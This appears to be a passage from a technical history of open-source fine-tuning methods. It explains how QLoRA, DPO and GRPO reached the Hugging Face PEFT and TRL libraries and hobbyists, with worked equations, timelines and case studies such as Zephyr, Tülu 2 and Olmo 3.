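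It is harder to say how much of the delay was due to the missing library. PEFT's announcement and LLaMA's release were two weeks apart, too close to separate their effects on the spread of language-model adapters. Stable Diffusion is more informative because Ryu had a popular model but no finished library, and wrote the necessary code. This suggests that people can be moved to write the software when they badly want to use a model, whereas GPT-J's availability did not have that effect. This is only one case, and it involves an image model, but it makes the shortage of desirable models seem the larger cause.

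### QLoRA arrived with everything in place

By May 2023 hobbyists had LLaMA, PEFT and a popular example to copy. Their remaining problem was memory, because LoRA still has to keep the frozen model loaded. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) solved much of this problem by storing each frozen weight in four bits while training a LoRA adapter on top.

Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so the choice of values matters. QLoRA groups weights into blocks of 64. It divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, which puts every weight between −1 and 1, and then rounds the result to the nearest of sixteen fixed levels. If the largest absolute value in a block is 0.100, a weight of 0.043 becomes 0.43, which QLoRA rounds to about 0.44 and later restores as 0.044.

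Trained weights follow a bell curve, with many values near zero and few at the extremes, so evenly spaced levels would waste some of the sixteen. Dettmers and colleagues therefore placed the levels closer together near zero, so that each represents roughly the same number of weights. Their format, 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), gave clearly better results in their tests than ordinary four-bit formats.

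Each block also needs its own 32-bit scaling number. With 64 weights per block, this adds half a bit per weight, so QLoRA compresses the scaling numbers too. That cuts the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight, saving about 3 GB on a model with 65 billion weights. If a long text causes a brief peak in memory use, the program temporarily moves some training data to the computer's ordinary memory.

The program stores the model's weights in four bits but calculates in 16. It expands each matrix to 16 bits only when needed for a calculation, then discards the expanded copy. The training signal passes through these frozen weights to the adapter, which stays in 16 bits and is the only part that changes.

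QLoRA reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, of which the weights take up about 34 GB (65 billion × 4.127 bits). A model of that size could then be fine-tuned on one professional card, and a model with 33 billion weights on a 24 GB gaming card. Dettmers and colleagues trained a 33-billion-weight chatbot, part of their Guanaco family, in under 12 hours on a single consumer card.

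Hugging Face's *Making LLMs even more accessible with bitsandbytes, 4-bit quantization and QLoRA* reports tests on a cheaper card with 16 GB of memory. LoRA with eight-bit weights ran out of memory on a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights. Training worked with QLoRA's format and some of the other memory savings, even on texts of 1,024 tokens.

Software support for QLoRA arrived within a day of the preprint, which is dated 23 May 2023. Hugging Face's post, listed under 24 May, described QLoRA as "introduced today" and already supported in its PEFT library. Users had to install the development version of the code because numbered releases didn't include QLoRA yet. The post also linked to a notebook that walked readers through a training run on Google's rented computers, so a tutorial was available within about a day too. The QLoRA team also published 32 trained adapters.

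QLoRA's inventors and the library maintainers had done the work of supporting it before the announcement, so outsiders did not have to understand and rebuild the method themselves. Tim Dettmers, one of the inventors, had written bitsandbytes, the compression library that Hugging Face already used for eight-bit models, and Hugging Face says it worked with that project on the four-bit version. *QLoRA Support*, the notes for PEFT's first numbered release with the method, credits Dettmers with the main code contribution. QLoRA also needed much less new code than LoRA had, because it used the same adapters, which PEFT could already train, save and load.

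LoRA and QLoRA therefore differed in how they were released, as well as in what was available to hobbyists at the time. If the QLoRA paper had offered only equations, hobbyists would surely have waited longer than a day to use the method. Still, even an equally well-organised launch in June 2021 would have given them no LLaMA to train. Usable code for LoRA did come out within the month, but it made little difference to amateurs for a year and a half.

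### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

QLoRA also corrected the common practice of putting adapters only on some attention matrices. When Dettmers and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on the Alpaca data, LoRA applied this way performed worse than full fine-tuning. It matched full fine-tuning when they put adapters on every linear layer, meaning every large matrix in the model's repeating blocks. Changing the rank r made no noticeable difference. The comparison was reasonably fair because they had also searched for good training settings for full fine-tuning, whose usual defaults turned out to be poor.

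Extra adapters use very little memory. In one 7-billion-weight example, the compressed model took 5,048 MB and a typical set of adapters took 26 MB. Using fewer adapters had therefore saved too little memory to be worthwhile.

PEFT users could apply this finding from the start, but they had to list the layers to train by name. A later release added a single option that selects all linear layers and cited QLoRA as the reason. Such a correction can spread more slowly than the method itself, because anyone following an older tutorial will keep using the old default without seeing an error message.

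There is also less evidence of equal quality for large models. Most of Dettmers and colleagues' direct comparisons with full fine-tuning used models of up to 3 billion weights, and none used the 65-billion-weight model that made QLoRA famous. They reported that their best chatbot reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on one benchmark, but warned that such benchmarks were not trustworthy.

Despite its caveats about quality, Hugging Face's current manual lists one advantage of LoRA besides saving resources: the model retains more of its earlier training. Li and colleagues say LoRA can also outperform full fine-tuning when full fine-tuning overfits a small dataset.

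### Hundreds of thousands of adapters

By late 2023 there were so many adapters that running them had become a research problem. In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) built a system that serves thousands of adapters from one copy of a base model on a graphics card. They wrote that people had created hundreds of thousands of adapters for language and image models. They cited the PEFT library for this figure but described no count, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude. It applies to the end of 2023 or soon after, because their November 2023 preprint was revised in 2024.

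Image models account for an unknown but probably large part of that total. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes tens of thousands of customised image models on sharing sites such as Civitai. A rank-32 adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is about 25 MB, while the whole model is about 5 GB.

Later software extended the method to larger models. The release notes *Support for QLoRA with DeepSpeed ZeRO3 and FSDP* describe a PEFT version that can fine-tune a LLaMA model with 70 billion weights on two 24 GB cards. In April 2026 Li and colleagues called LoRA the de facto standard for fine-tuning with few trained weights and counted dozens of variants. The *peft* page of pypilb.vercel.app, a ranking of Python packages, showed 8.8 million downloads of PEFT in 30 days in the spring of 2026, although many must have been automatic installations.

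People still use the original LoRA from 2021 and QLoRA from 2023, despite all the variants. For example, *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, a September 2026 preprint, trains a language model to describe what proteins do. It uses the original LoRA formula, QLoRA's four-bit format and the PEFT library.

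## Why did DPO reach a library months before it produced good models?

Stanford researchers posted the DPO preprint on 29 May 2023. Hugging Face's TRL library supported DPO about two months later, but the first DPO model to attract wide attention, Zephyr, didn't come out until October. In between, people had working code but did not yet know which data and settings to use.

### What DPO replaced

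DPO simplifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT. RLHF relies on a reward model and the PPO algorithm, with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, usually a supervised fine-tuned model. Without the penalty, the language model can drift into writing odd text that the reward model happens to score highly.

RLHF is expensive and often unstable. The language model has to write new answers throughout training, which is slow, and the developer has to manage three large models, according to Tunstall and Beeching's *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO needs only two, the model in training and a frozen copy of it, and learns directly from pairs of answers that people have already compared.

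### From the reward to the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as the older method, which is to find the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a question, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the answer's reward. E is the average over questions and the model's answers. The reference model π_ref is the frozen copy, and KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty for that movement.

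Researchers already knew the exact solution to this problem:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The ideal model's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which takes far too much computation to calculate, so the solution had been of little practical use.

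Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

They then put this into the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons. It gives the probability that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Both answers respond to the same question, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a loss that a computer can calculate:

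L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

The better answer is y_w, the worse one is y_l, and π_θ is the model in training, with weights θ. Each fraction is an answer's probability now divided by its probability before training, and the logarithm of that fraction is the answer's log-ratio. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average of L over all pairs.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the better answer has become about 7.4 times as likely as before, which is a log-ratio of +2. The worse answer has fallen to about 0.37 times its old probability, a log-ratio of −1. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is about 0.554. Both log-ratios are zero at the start of training, which gives a loss of 0.693, so the model has improved. If it had moved the wrong way, to a margin of −0.3, the loss would be 0.854.

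The formula also makes the program push harder on pairs that the model gets wrong. The strength of the push is proportional to σ of minus the margin, which is about 0.43 for the first case above and 0.57 for the reversed one. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method that raised the probability of good answers and lowered that of bad ones without this weighting, the model wrote summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

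The loss depends only on the margin, though. Log-ratios of −3 and −6 also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554, even though the better answer has become much less likely. Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* of a 2026 course on post-training that this happens in real training runs.

### Two months to a library

DPO was easy to add to existing software. The new loss took four to six lines of code, according to *RLHF progress*, a post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects. TRL 0.5.0 added a DPO trainer by Kashif Rasul, according to PyUp's copy of the release notes. Hugging Face released that version on 2 August 2023, 65 days after the preprint. People who installed TRL's development version could have used the trainer somewhat earlier.

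Outside tutorials followed within the month. On 30 August 2023, the data company Argilla and its partner MantisNLP explained the method in *RLHF and alternatives* and listed what a user must give the trainer. Hugging Face's own tutorial, on fine-tuning Llama 2 with DPO, probably also came out in August.

The models took longer. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes Hugging Face's model of the same name, which has 7 billion weights. Tülu 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington with up to 70 billion weights, followed a month later. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest as the first stable use of DPO at that size.

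| Date | Step | Time since the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2023 | DPO preprint | none |
| 2 August 2023 | DPO trainer in TRL 0.5.0 | 65 days |
| 30 August 2023 | Argilla's tutorial | 93 days |
| October 2023 | Zephyr | about 5 months |
| November 2023 | Tülu 2 | about 6 months |

By the usual measure, DPO's library lag was just over two months, compared with 17 to 20 months for LoRA. This lag measures how soon people could easily run DPO, but not how soon they could get a good model out of it.

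### What the code left out

A training recipe is everything a developer must decide besides the algorithm: the starting model, the data, the length of training and the settings. Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, recalls in the lecture that people needed until about the autumn of 2023 to find the right data and settings for DPO. Lambert was speaking three years later, but had already written in the Interconnects post, when Tülu 2 came out, that progress had taken longer than expected.

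Little in the DPO paper suggested that good models would take months longer to appear. Rafailov and colleagues reported strong results with almost no tuning. On a test of summarising forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. But the experiments covered three fairly narrow tasks and models of up to 6 billion weights, and did not show how to make a general chatbot.

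The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was probably the setting that caused the most trouble. Zephyr and Tülu 2 both used 5 × 10⁻⁷. According to Interconnects, many practitioners found this confusingly low because the usual default was about 3 × 10⁻⁴, 600 times higher. Even Zephyr's own supervised fine-tuning used a rate 40 times higher than its DPO stage. Ivison and colleagues write that the low rate was necessary for DPO to be stable and effective.

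Oddly, the final version of the DPO paper itself gives a default learning rate of 10⁻⁶, only twice Zephyr's, in an appendix. Somebody who copied the paper's settings would have started close to the right value, but adapting familiar settings from ordinary fine-tuning could easily have led to a rate hundreds of times too high.

The data changed too. Few open datasets of better and worse answers were both large and good. *UltraFeedback* (2023) appeared in October, two months after the trainer. It collected four answers from various models to each of about 64,000 prompts and used GPT-4 to rate them. A reward model trained on these ratings agreed with human preferences more often than earlier open reward models did, by over 6% on average. This is some evidence that the data was better, and it doesn't depend on the results of DPO training.

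Zephyr and Tülu 2 both used a low learning rate and UltraFeedback, so comparing them can't show which mattered more. Lambert thought at the time that the low learning rate was clearly necessary and suspected that UltraFeedback also helped.

Zephyr also started from a new model, Mistral 7B, which its makers considered the best of its size. A new model can't have been essential, because Tülu 2 started from Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, before TRL supported DPO.

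Lack of expertise with the software is an even weaker explanation. Zephyr's team included Rasul, who had contributed the DPO trainer, and Leandro von Werra, who created TRL, and it thanked three of DPO's inventors for their advice. The team still published its model more than two months after the code's release.

### Zephyr and Tülu 2

Zephyr's makers got nearly all their post-training data from other models. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5. The resulting model capitalised words wrongly and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They then corrected the capitalisation in the data, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 conversations.

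For the DPO stage, they turned UltraFeedback's ratings into pairs by taking the highest-scoring answer as the better one and picking the worse one at random from the other three. Always using the lowest-scoring answer would have made the pairs less varied and the two answers in each pair too easy to tell apart. They went through the pairs three times, with β set to 0.1. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 data-centre processors.

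Zephyr's developers tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times Zephyr's size that Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons and Llama 2 Chat won 92.7%. GPT-4 scored 8.99 on MT-Bench, and Zephyr was much weaker than the leading closed models in mathematics and coding.

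Tunstall and colleagues also trained versions that skipped or replaced one of the stages. These versions went through the preference data only once, so they scored lower than the finished model.

| Training after Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then more of it on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
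| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

A hobbyist who ran DPO directly on a raw model would therefore have got a nearly useless model. It had never properly learned the format of a conversation and kept printing the markers that separate the speakers. The result in the third row is more surprising, because training the model on only the best answers in UltraFeedback made it worse. The benefit of DPO must therefore have come from the contrast between better and worse answers.

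On AlpacaEval, though, one pass of DPO gained less than half a point, well within the margin of error. Most of the improvement came with further passes, during which the model fitted its training pairs perfectly. Practitioners usually take that as a sign of overfitting and stop. Nobody could have learned from the code that test scores would also keep rising in this case.

Ivison and colleagues then applied Zephyr's DPO settings to models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. The largest took about a week to train on 512 cores of Google's own processors. Lambert wrote that the first attempt at that size succeeded, which had never happened before in his career. The team used a separate implementation in another programming framework instead of TRL's trainer. People had spent most of the summer and autumn looking for the recipe, and it then took about a month to apply it with new code, to a new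 starting model and at ten times the size.

Whether these were good models depends on the test. DPO raised the 70-billion-weight model's AlpacaEval score from 86.6% to 95.1%, but lowered its score on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, from 53.6 to 35.8. The model's average over seven tests fell slightly. The 7-billion-weight model's MT-Bench score hardly changed.

There are also reasons to distrust the gains. GPT-4 had rated the training data and then judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4 rates highly. Language models used as judges also tend to favour long answers, and Zephyr's were nearly twice as long as those of the Tülu 2 model of the same size. Lambert raised both problems at the time. Some of UltraFeedback's prompts came from the TruthfulQA benchmark, so both models' scores on it were unreliable.

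Zephyr's makers aimed only at helpfulness, filtered their data for it, and left safety for later work. Ivison and colleagues found that Zephyr produced toxic output 64% of the time on ToxiGen, a test designed to provoke hateful statements about minority groups. Their own DPO model of the same size did so 0.5% of the time, so the problem was Zephyr's training data rather than DPO itself.

### When did amateurs start?

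Hugging Face did not invent DPO, so Zephyr counts as an outside upload, and DPO's upload lag was at most about five months. It is unclear when the first amateur uploaded a DPO model. TRL began automatically tagging models with their training method in version 0.7.5, released on 22 December 2023 (*IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer*), so earlier DPO models may carry no tag, and anyone counting them has to rely on names and descriptions. A week later, the chipmaker Cerebras announced BTLM-Chat in *fine tuning language models using direct preference optimization* and put the model on the Hub, but Cerebras is a company, so this was not an amateur upload.

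A blogger's notes give a firmer date for amateur training, though not for an upload. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) Training Note* (Clay, 2024) describes fine-tuning a model with DPO and includes an update dated 27 December 2023, seven months after the preprint. Clay started from Hugging Face's example program for Llama 2, which had a default learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times Zephyr's. This comparison exaggerates the mismatch because the program trained a LoRA adapter, and adapters generally need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Still, two months after Zephyr, a hobbyist could follow the library's own example and get settings very different from those of the best-known DPO model.

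Clay was also puzzled that the training run used memory for two models. With LoRA, the frozen reference model should need no second copy, because switching off the adapter restores the original model. The example program loads the model twice, which probably explains the extra memory use. In his lecture, Lambert suggests another way to save memory, by calculating the reference model's probabilities once in advance and storing them. This cuts peak memory use by about half, and TRL had added support for it five days before Clay's update.

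Argilla's tutorial gave no learning rate and said the reference model is usually the version from before supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues instead use the version from after that stage when they have it. With the earlier version as reference, the program would run without an error message, but the log-ratios wouldn't be zero at the start, and the penalty would pull the model back towards one that can't yet hold a conversation.

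Hobbyists had the hardware for DPO. According to a GitHub project page, *Scripts for fine-tuning Llama 2 using the Hugging Face TRL library*, one RTX 4090 can train Llama 2 models with 7 or 13 billion weights with DPO. But that requires adapters or compression, and the proven recipe used full fine-tuning. Tunstall and colleagues expected LoRA to work about as well but didn't test it. Ivison and colleagues tried QLoRA in the supervised stage, found that it did clearly worse at open-ended writing, and didn't use it for DPO.

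Later uploads show how little skill an upload requires. Chakraborty's model card for *llama2 7b dpo orca mini* describes it as a learning project trained on 500 pairs. The card for Evan-Lin's *dpo-llama-chat* still contains the automatic reminder to proofread it. According to its training results, the model ranked 93% of its test pairs correctly, but the reward was −1.37 for the better answers and −4.40 for the worse ones. In DPO the reward is β times the log-ratio, so a negative figure means the better answers had on average become less likely. Lambert warns about this effect in the lecture. It doesn't prove the model is bad, and Lambert called falling rewards normal in 2023, but a beginner could hardly tell from the numbers whether the training had worked.

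The library's manual has since come to include some of the missing knowledge. The first DPO example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* now trains on UltraFeedback, so a beginner who copies it at least starts with suitable data.

### Olmo 3

Professionals still have to work out the recipe for each new model. Geng and Lambert describe a recent case in the slides for their July 2026 talk, *Research in the Wild*. They tried to use a research result from early 2025 in Olmo 3, an open model released at the end of that year.

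Geng and Lambert studied what makes a good training pair. Their starting model solved 76.0% of the problems in GSM, a test of school mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a weaker model with 3 billion weights lowered this to 70.3%, and answers from a much weaker one with 1 billion weights lowered it to 46.4%. But DPO, with the 3-billion-weight model's answers as the better ones and the 1-billion-weight model's as the worse, raised the starting model's score to 81.5%. Geng and Lambert argue that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good the better one is. This fits the earlier result from Zephyr, where training on the best answers alone had made the model worse.

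If that is right, preference data can be much cheaper. The existing recipe collected answers from 22 models and paid for GPT-4o to judge them. The new one used two small models and assumed the larger one's answer was better. For Olmo 3, according to Lambert's lecture, the team paired answers from two Qwen models, one with 32 billion weights and one with 0.6 billion.

The simple version was not enough, so the team combined such pairs with judged ones, after adding weak models to the pool and choosing the worst answer as the rejected one. They also ran into problems that the research had never covered. Models trained on other companies' outputs identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Scores on tests for invented facts improved, while the model seemed to invent more facts in ordinary use. Geng and Lambert connect this with a bias towards length. The team still had no good account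 of how to mix different kinds of prompt. Training at larger scale caused other failures, which they fixed by changing how the processors communicated and how the software divided the model among them.

The order of the stages also caused trouble. Researchers usually study preference training by itself, but at a laboratory it is one step in a sequence, and other people are changing the earlier steps at the same time. One supervised model could score lower than another and yet be much better after DPO, so the Olmo team couldn't just pick the best model at each stage. Tunstall and Beeching's slides on Zephyr had already included this among their training tips, but the team still had to run DPO on its own supervised models and compare the results to choose one.

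Lambert now thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. Researchers have proposed many variants, including KTO, ORPO and SimPO, but he thinks the choice between them matters far less than the starting model and the data.

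## What makes a method spread quickly, slowly or not at all?

GRPO had been public for almost a year before the TRL library supported it. Eight days after TRL released that support, hobbyists could run GRPO on a single gaming card. The paper hadn't changed, but DeepSeek, the Chinese company that invented the method, had since used it to train a famous model.

### How GRPO scores answers

Reinforcement learning has to judge whether an answer was better than the model usually manages. PPO relies on a value model for this, a second network that predicts what reward an unfinished answer will earn. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, point out that this network is usually about as large as the language model and takes up a lot of memory. It may also be hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer. GRPO does without it. The language model writes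 several answers to the same question, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and a checking program gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the tokens of the first and last answers a little more likely and the tokens of the other two a little less likely.

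If only the first answer had been correct, it would have scored about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DAPO, a variant from 2025, therefore keeps only questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) explains.

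The program also limits how far each update can go. It divides a token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer, which gives a ratio ρ, and maximises

min(ρ · score, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · score)

With ε set to 0.2, making a token in a good answer more likely brings no further gain once it is 20% more likely than before. A KL penalty, like the one in RLHF, keeps the model near its starting point.

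Even an expert could find this puzzling. On 15 January 2025, while working on the GRPO code, TRL maintainer Quentin Gallouédec posted a derivation that led him to conclude that GRPO just keeps the model close to its starting point. The post is in *trl metrics*, Hugging Face's collection of TRL's public discussions. He reasoned that if the model gets only one update per batch of answers, ρ is exactly 1, so the scores in a group, which add up to zero, cancel out and only the penalty remains. The algebra is right, but training follows the slope of the objective, which isn't zero. In the example, the scores +1, −1, −1 and +1 add up to zero, but the total rises as soon as the first answer becomes more likely and the second less likely.

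### Before and after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. TRL 0.14.0, the first numbered version with a GRPO trainer, came out nine days later, according to the release dates in von Werra's *trl 1.0.0* (2026). Two days after that, Schmid published *Mini-R1* (2025), a tutorial on reproducing R1's "aha moment", when a model in training learns to stop and reconsider its first approach. Daniel and Michael's *Train your own R1 reasoning model with Unsloth (GRPO)* (2025) then announced a version that needed only 7 GB of graphics memory.

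| Date | Step | Days from R1's release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | GRPO preprint | about 350 before |
| 13 January 2025 | Discussion of TRL's GRPO code under way | 7 before |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| 29 January 2025 | TRL 0.14.0 | 9 after |
| 31 January 2025 | Schmid's tutorial | 11 after |
| 6 February 2025 | Unsloth version for 7 GB | 17 after |
| 20 February 2025 | Unsloth version for 5 GB | 31 after |

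TRL's work on GRPO began too early for R1's release to have caused it. There were other reasons to add the method, such as its use in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which the newsletter kaitchup mentions. TRL would probably have had a GRPO trainer in early 2025 even without R1.

The release of R1 explains the spread of GRPO much better than the method's efficiency does. Schmid's tutorial opens with the shock of that release, and Unsloth's announcement has R1 in its title. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, also thinks the method became popular mainly through open reasoning models such as R1. *Reasoning Curriculum* gives efficiency as a second reason, but GRPO was just as efficient in February 2024, so efficiency can't explain why people waited until January 2025.

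The 2024 paper that introduced GRPO was easy to overlook. Its title is about mathematics, and much of it describes how the team collected 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. GRPO then raised the model's score on MATH, a test of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. That was a solid gain, but it gave hobbyists little reason to learn reinforcement learning. R1, by contrast, rivalled OpenAI's o1 in complex reasoning, according to Schmid, and anyone could download it.

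R1 also made the method easier to copy. Shao and colleagues had trained a reward model to score the answers. For R1's reasoning stage, DeepSeek used fixed rules instead, so a hobbyist could write a short program that checks the final answer. The settings people use come from R1 as well. In Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a part of TRL's manual that matches papers with code, the example for the original GRPO paper uses R1's settings: 16 answers per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long. Shao and colleagues give several settings of their own, including 64 answers per question and a limit of 1,024 tokens, although the example includes a comment that they give none.

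GRPO spread for reasons other than being the best training method available. The blogger kalomaze, in *Why does GRPO work?*, considers it arguably worse than PPO at learning, but simpler, and presumes that the leading labs still use PPO. In DeepSeek's own results, supervised training on answers from the large R1 worked better for small models than reinforcement learning from scratch, as Hugging Face's index also notes. A hobbyist who only wanted a good small reasoning model would have done better by training it on R1's answers, but many people seem to have wanted to watch a model learn to reason.

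### The cost came down after the demand appeared

GRPO needed a lot of memory at first. Unsloth's developers calculated that training a Llama model with 8 billion weights on texts of 20,000 tokens took 510.8 GB with TRL's standard setup. In *Long-context GRPO* (2025), Daniel and Michael announced a version that used 90% less memory than other implementations with LoRA or QLoRA, and could train a model with 1.5 billion weights in 5 GB. Unsloth also says it was the first to make GRPO work with LoRA and QLoRA. These are the company's claims about its own product, but kaitchup independently used Unsloth to train a model with 14 billion weights on one consumer graphics card.

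GRPO is still slow even with Unsloth's work, because it has to generate all its answers before it can learn from them. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) estimates how long this takes in a typical training step with 64 questions and eight answers to each. On one H100, a data-centre processor, a model with 7 billion weights needs about three minutes to write answers of 2,000 tokens. A model with 32 billion weights needs about 3.7 hours for answers of 32,000 tokens, and a training run has many such steps. So hobbyists can train small models on short answers, but most can't train large models on long reasoning.

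Unsloth published its memory savings after R1 had made people want to use GRPO. The high memory requirement may have put off a few people in 2024, but once enough people were interested, developers reduced it within weeks.

### A close relative without a famous model

The nearest thing to a test of how GRPO would have spread without R1 is RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which researchers at the company Cohere also published in February 2024. RLOO scores each answer by subtracting the average reward of the other answers in the group from its own reward. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first answer scores 1 − 1/3, or +2/3, and the second scores 0 − 2/3, or −2/3. The four scores differ from GRPO's only in size.

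TRL added RLOO in version 0.9.3, which came out on 5 June 2024, almost eight months before the GRPO trainer. A copy of the release notes kept by the security company Safety lists RLOO first among the new features. A week after the release, Hugging Face published an article called *Putting RL back in RLHF*. According to Hugging Face, large parts of the code for RLOO and GRPO match almost line for line.

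There was no comparable rush to use RLOO. In January 2025, Gallouédec thought it had been added recently enough that the team could still change it in ways that would break users' programs. That suggests few people depended on it. According to Wolfe, GRPO is now the most common choice for training open reasoning models.

The comparison is imperfect because Cohere presented RLOO as a method for learning from human feedback, which requires a reward model, while R1 introduced people to GRPO as a way to learn from checkable answers. Still, RLOO had the library, the article and nearly the same mathematics, but lacked a widely discussed model.

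### What happened to DPO's successors

DPO led to many variants. IPO sets a target for the gap between the better and worse answers, because DPO's loss keeps falling as that gap grows, so training never stops pushing the answers apart. KTO needs only single answers marked as good or bad, not pairs. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and needs no reference model. SimPO also drops the reference model, and it scores an answer by its average log-probability per token so that length matters less.

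| Method | Preprint | First numbered TRL release | Status in TRL, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | October 2023 | 22 December 2023 | Option in the stable DPO trainer |
| KTO | February 2024 | 22 December 2023 | Stable |
| ORPO | March 2024 | 11 April 2024 | Experimental |
| SimPO | May 2024 | 8 July 2024 | Option in the experimental CPO trainer |

All four reached TRL within about two months, faster than GRPO did. KTO arrived before its preprint, so the maintainers must have worked from an earlier description. The release notes copied by PyUp show that Kashif Rasul, who had written the DPO trainer, added IPO and KTO. Each needed little more than a new loss function in code he already knew. ORPO got its own trainer, which was announced in *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes* along with one for CPO, a related method. One of CPO's inventors, who uses the name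 fe1ixxu, contributed the CPO code.

So the library lag is a poor guide to which methods people went on to use. TRL's division of methods into stable and experimental is a better one. Hugging Face promises not to break the stable methods without warning, but doesn't promise this for the experimental ones. It moves a method to the stable group when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. When version 1.0 came out in March 2026, the stable group included supervised fine-tuning, reward models, DPO, RLOO and GRPO.

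By August 2026, Hugging Face had removed the experimental label from KTO but not from ORPO or CPO. PPO, which made the first ChatGPT possible, was also labeled experimental. KTO's promotion is only partial evidence of its popularity, because the maintainers had spent several releases making its code resemble DPO's, which made it easier to maintain. RLOO probably benefits in the same way from its similarity to GRPO.

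Hugging Face compared TRL with eight other libraries in March 2026 and listed DPO in four of them, KTO and ORPO in one, and IPO and SimPO in another. This is a rough check because such lists can miss options, but DPO is clearly more widely supported than the methods meant to replace it.

The successors had small advantages over a method that already worked. KTO's advantage is probably the easiest to notice, because a website with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collects the data KTO needs. Hugging Face used ORPO in April 2024 to train a Zephyr model with 141 billion weights, but ORPO is still experimental. Evidently, a well-known model isn't enough to spread a method if users can't see what the method contributed.

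### What a library does for the next step

Once a method is in TRL, later methods like it arrive much faster. GRPO took almost a year to get there. DAPO and another variant, Dr. GRPO, both date from March 2025, and parts of both were in TRL 0.16.0 on 22 March. Dr. GRPO's main change to the scores was to remove the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or wrong. Because TRL already had a working GRPO trainer, this change required one new option.

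Hugging Face also organises the code so that methods can be added quickly. Programmers normally avoid duplicating code, but TRL's maintainers do it deliberately, keeping the DPO and KTO trainers as separate programs so that a change to one can't break the other. They made an early attempt to put all ways of judging answers into one framework, but it went almost unused. The experimental section lets them accept a method before anyone knows whether it will last. Hugging Face argues that refusing immature methods would make TRL irrelevant within months.

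TRL shortens the step from training to upload too. Since version 0.12.0, released in November 2024, it has automatically written a model card when a user publishes a model, with links to the base model, the data and the paper behind the method. In spring 2026 Gallouédec, posting as qgallouedec, reported more than 130,000 public models on the Hub trained with TRL. This is a better measure of use than the library's download count because somebody had to finish and publish each model, but it leaves out models that people keep private.

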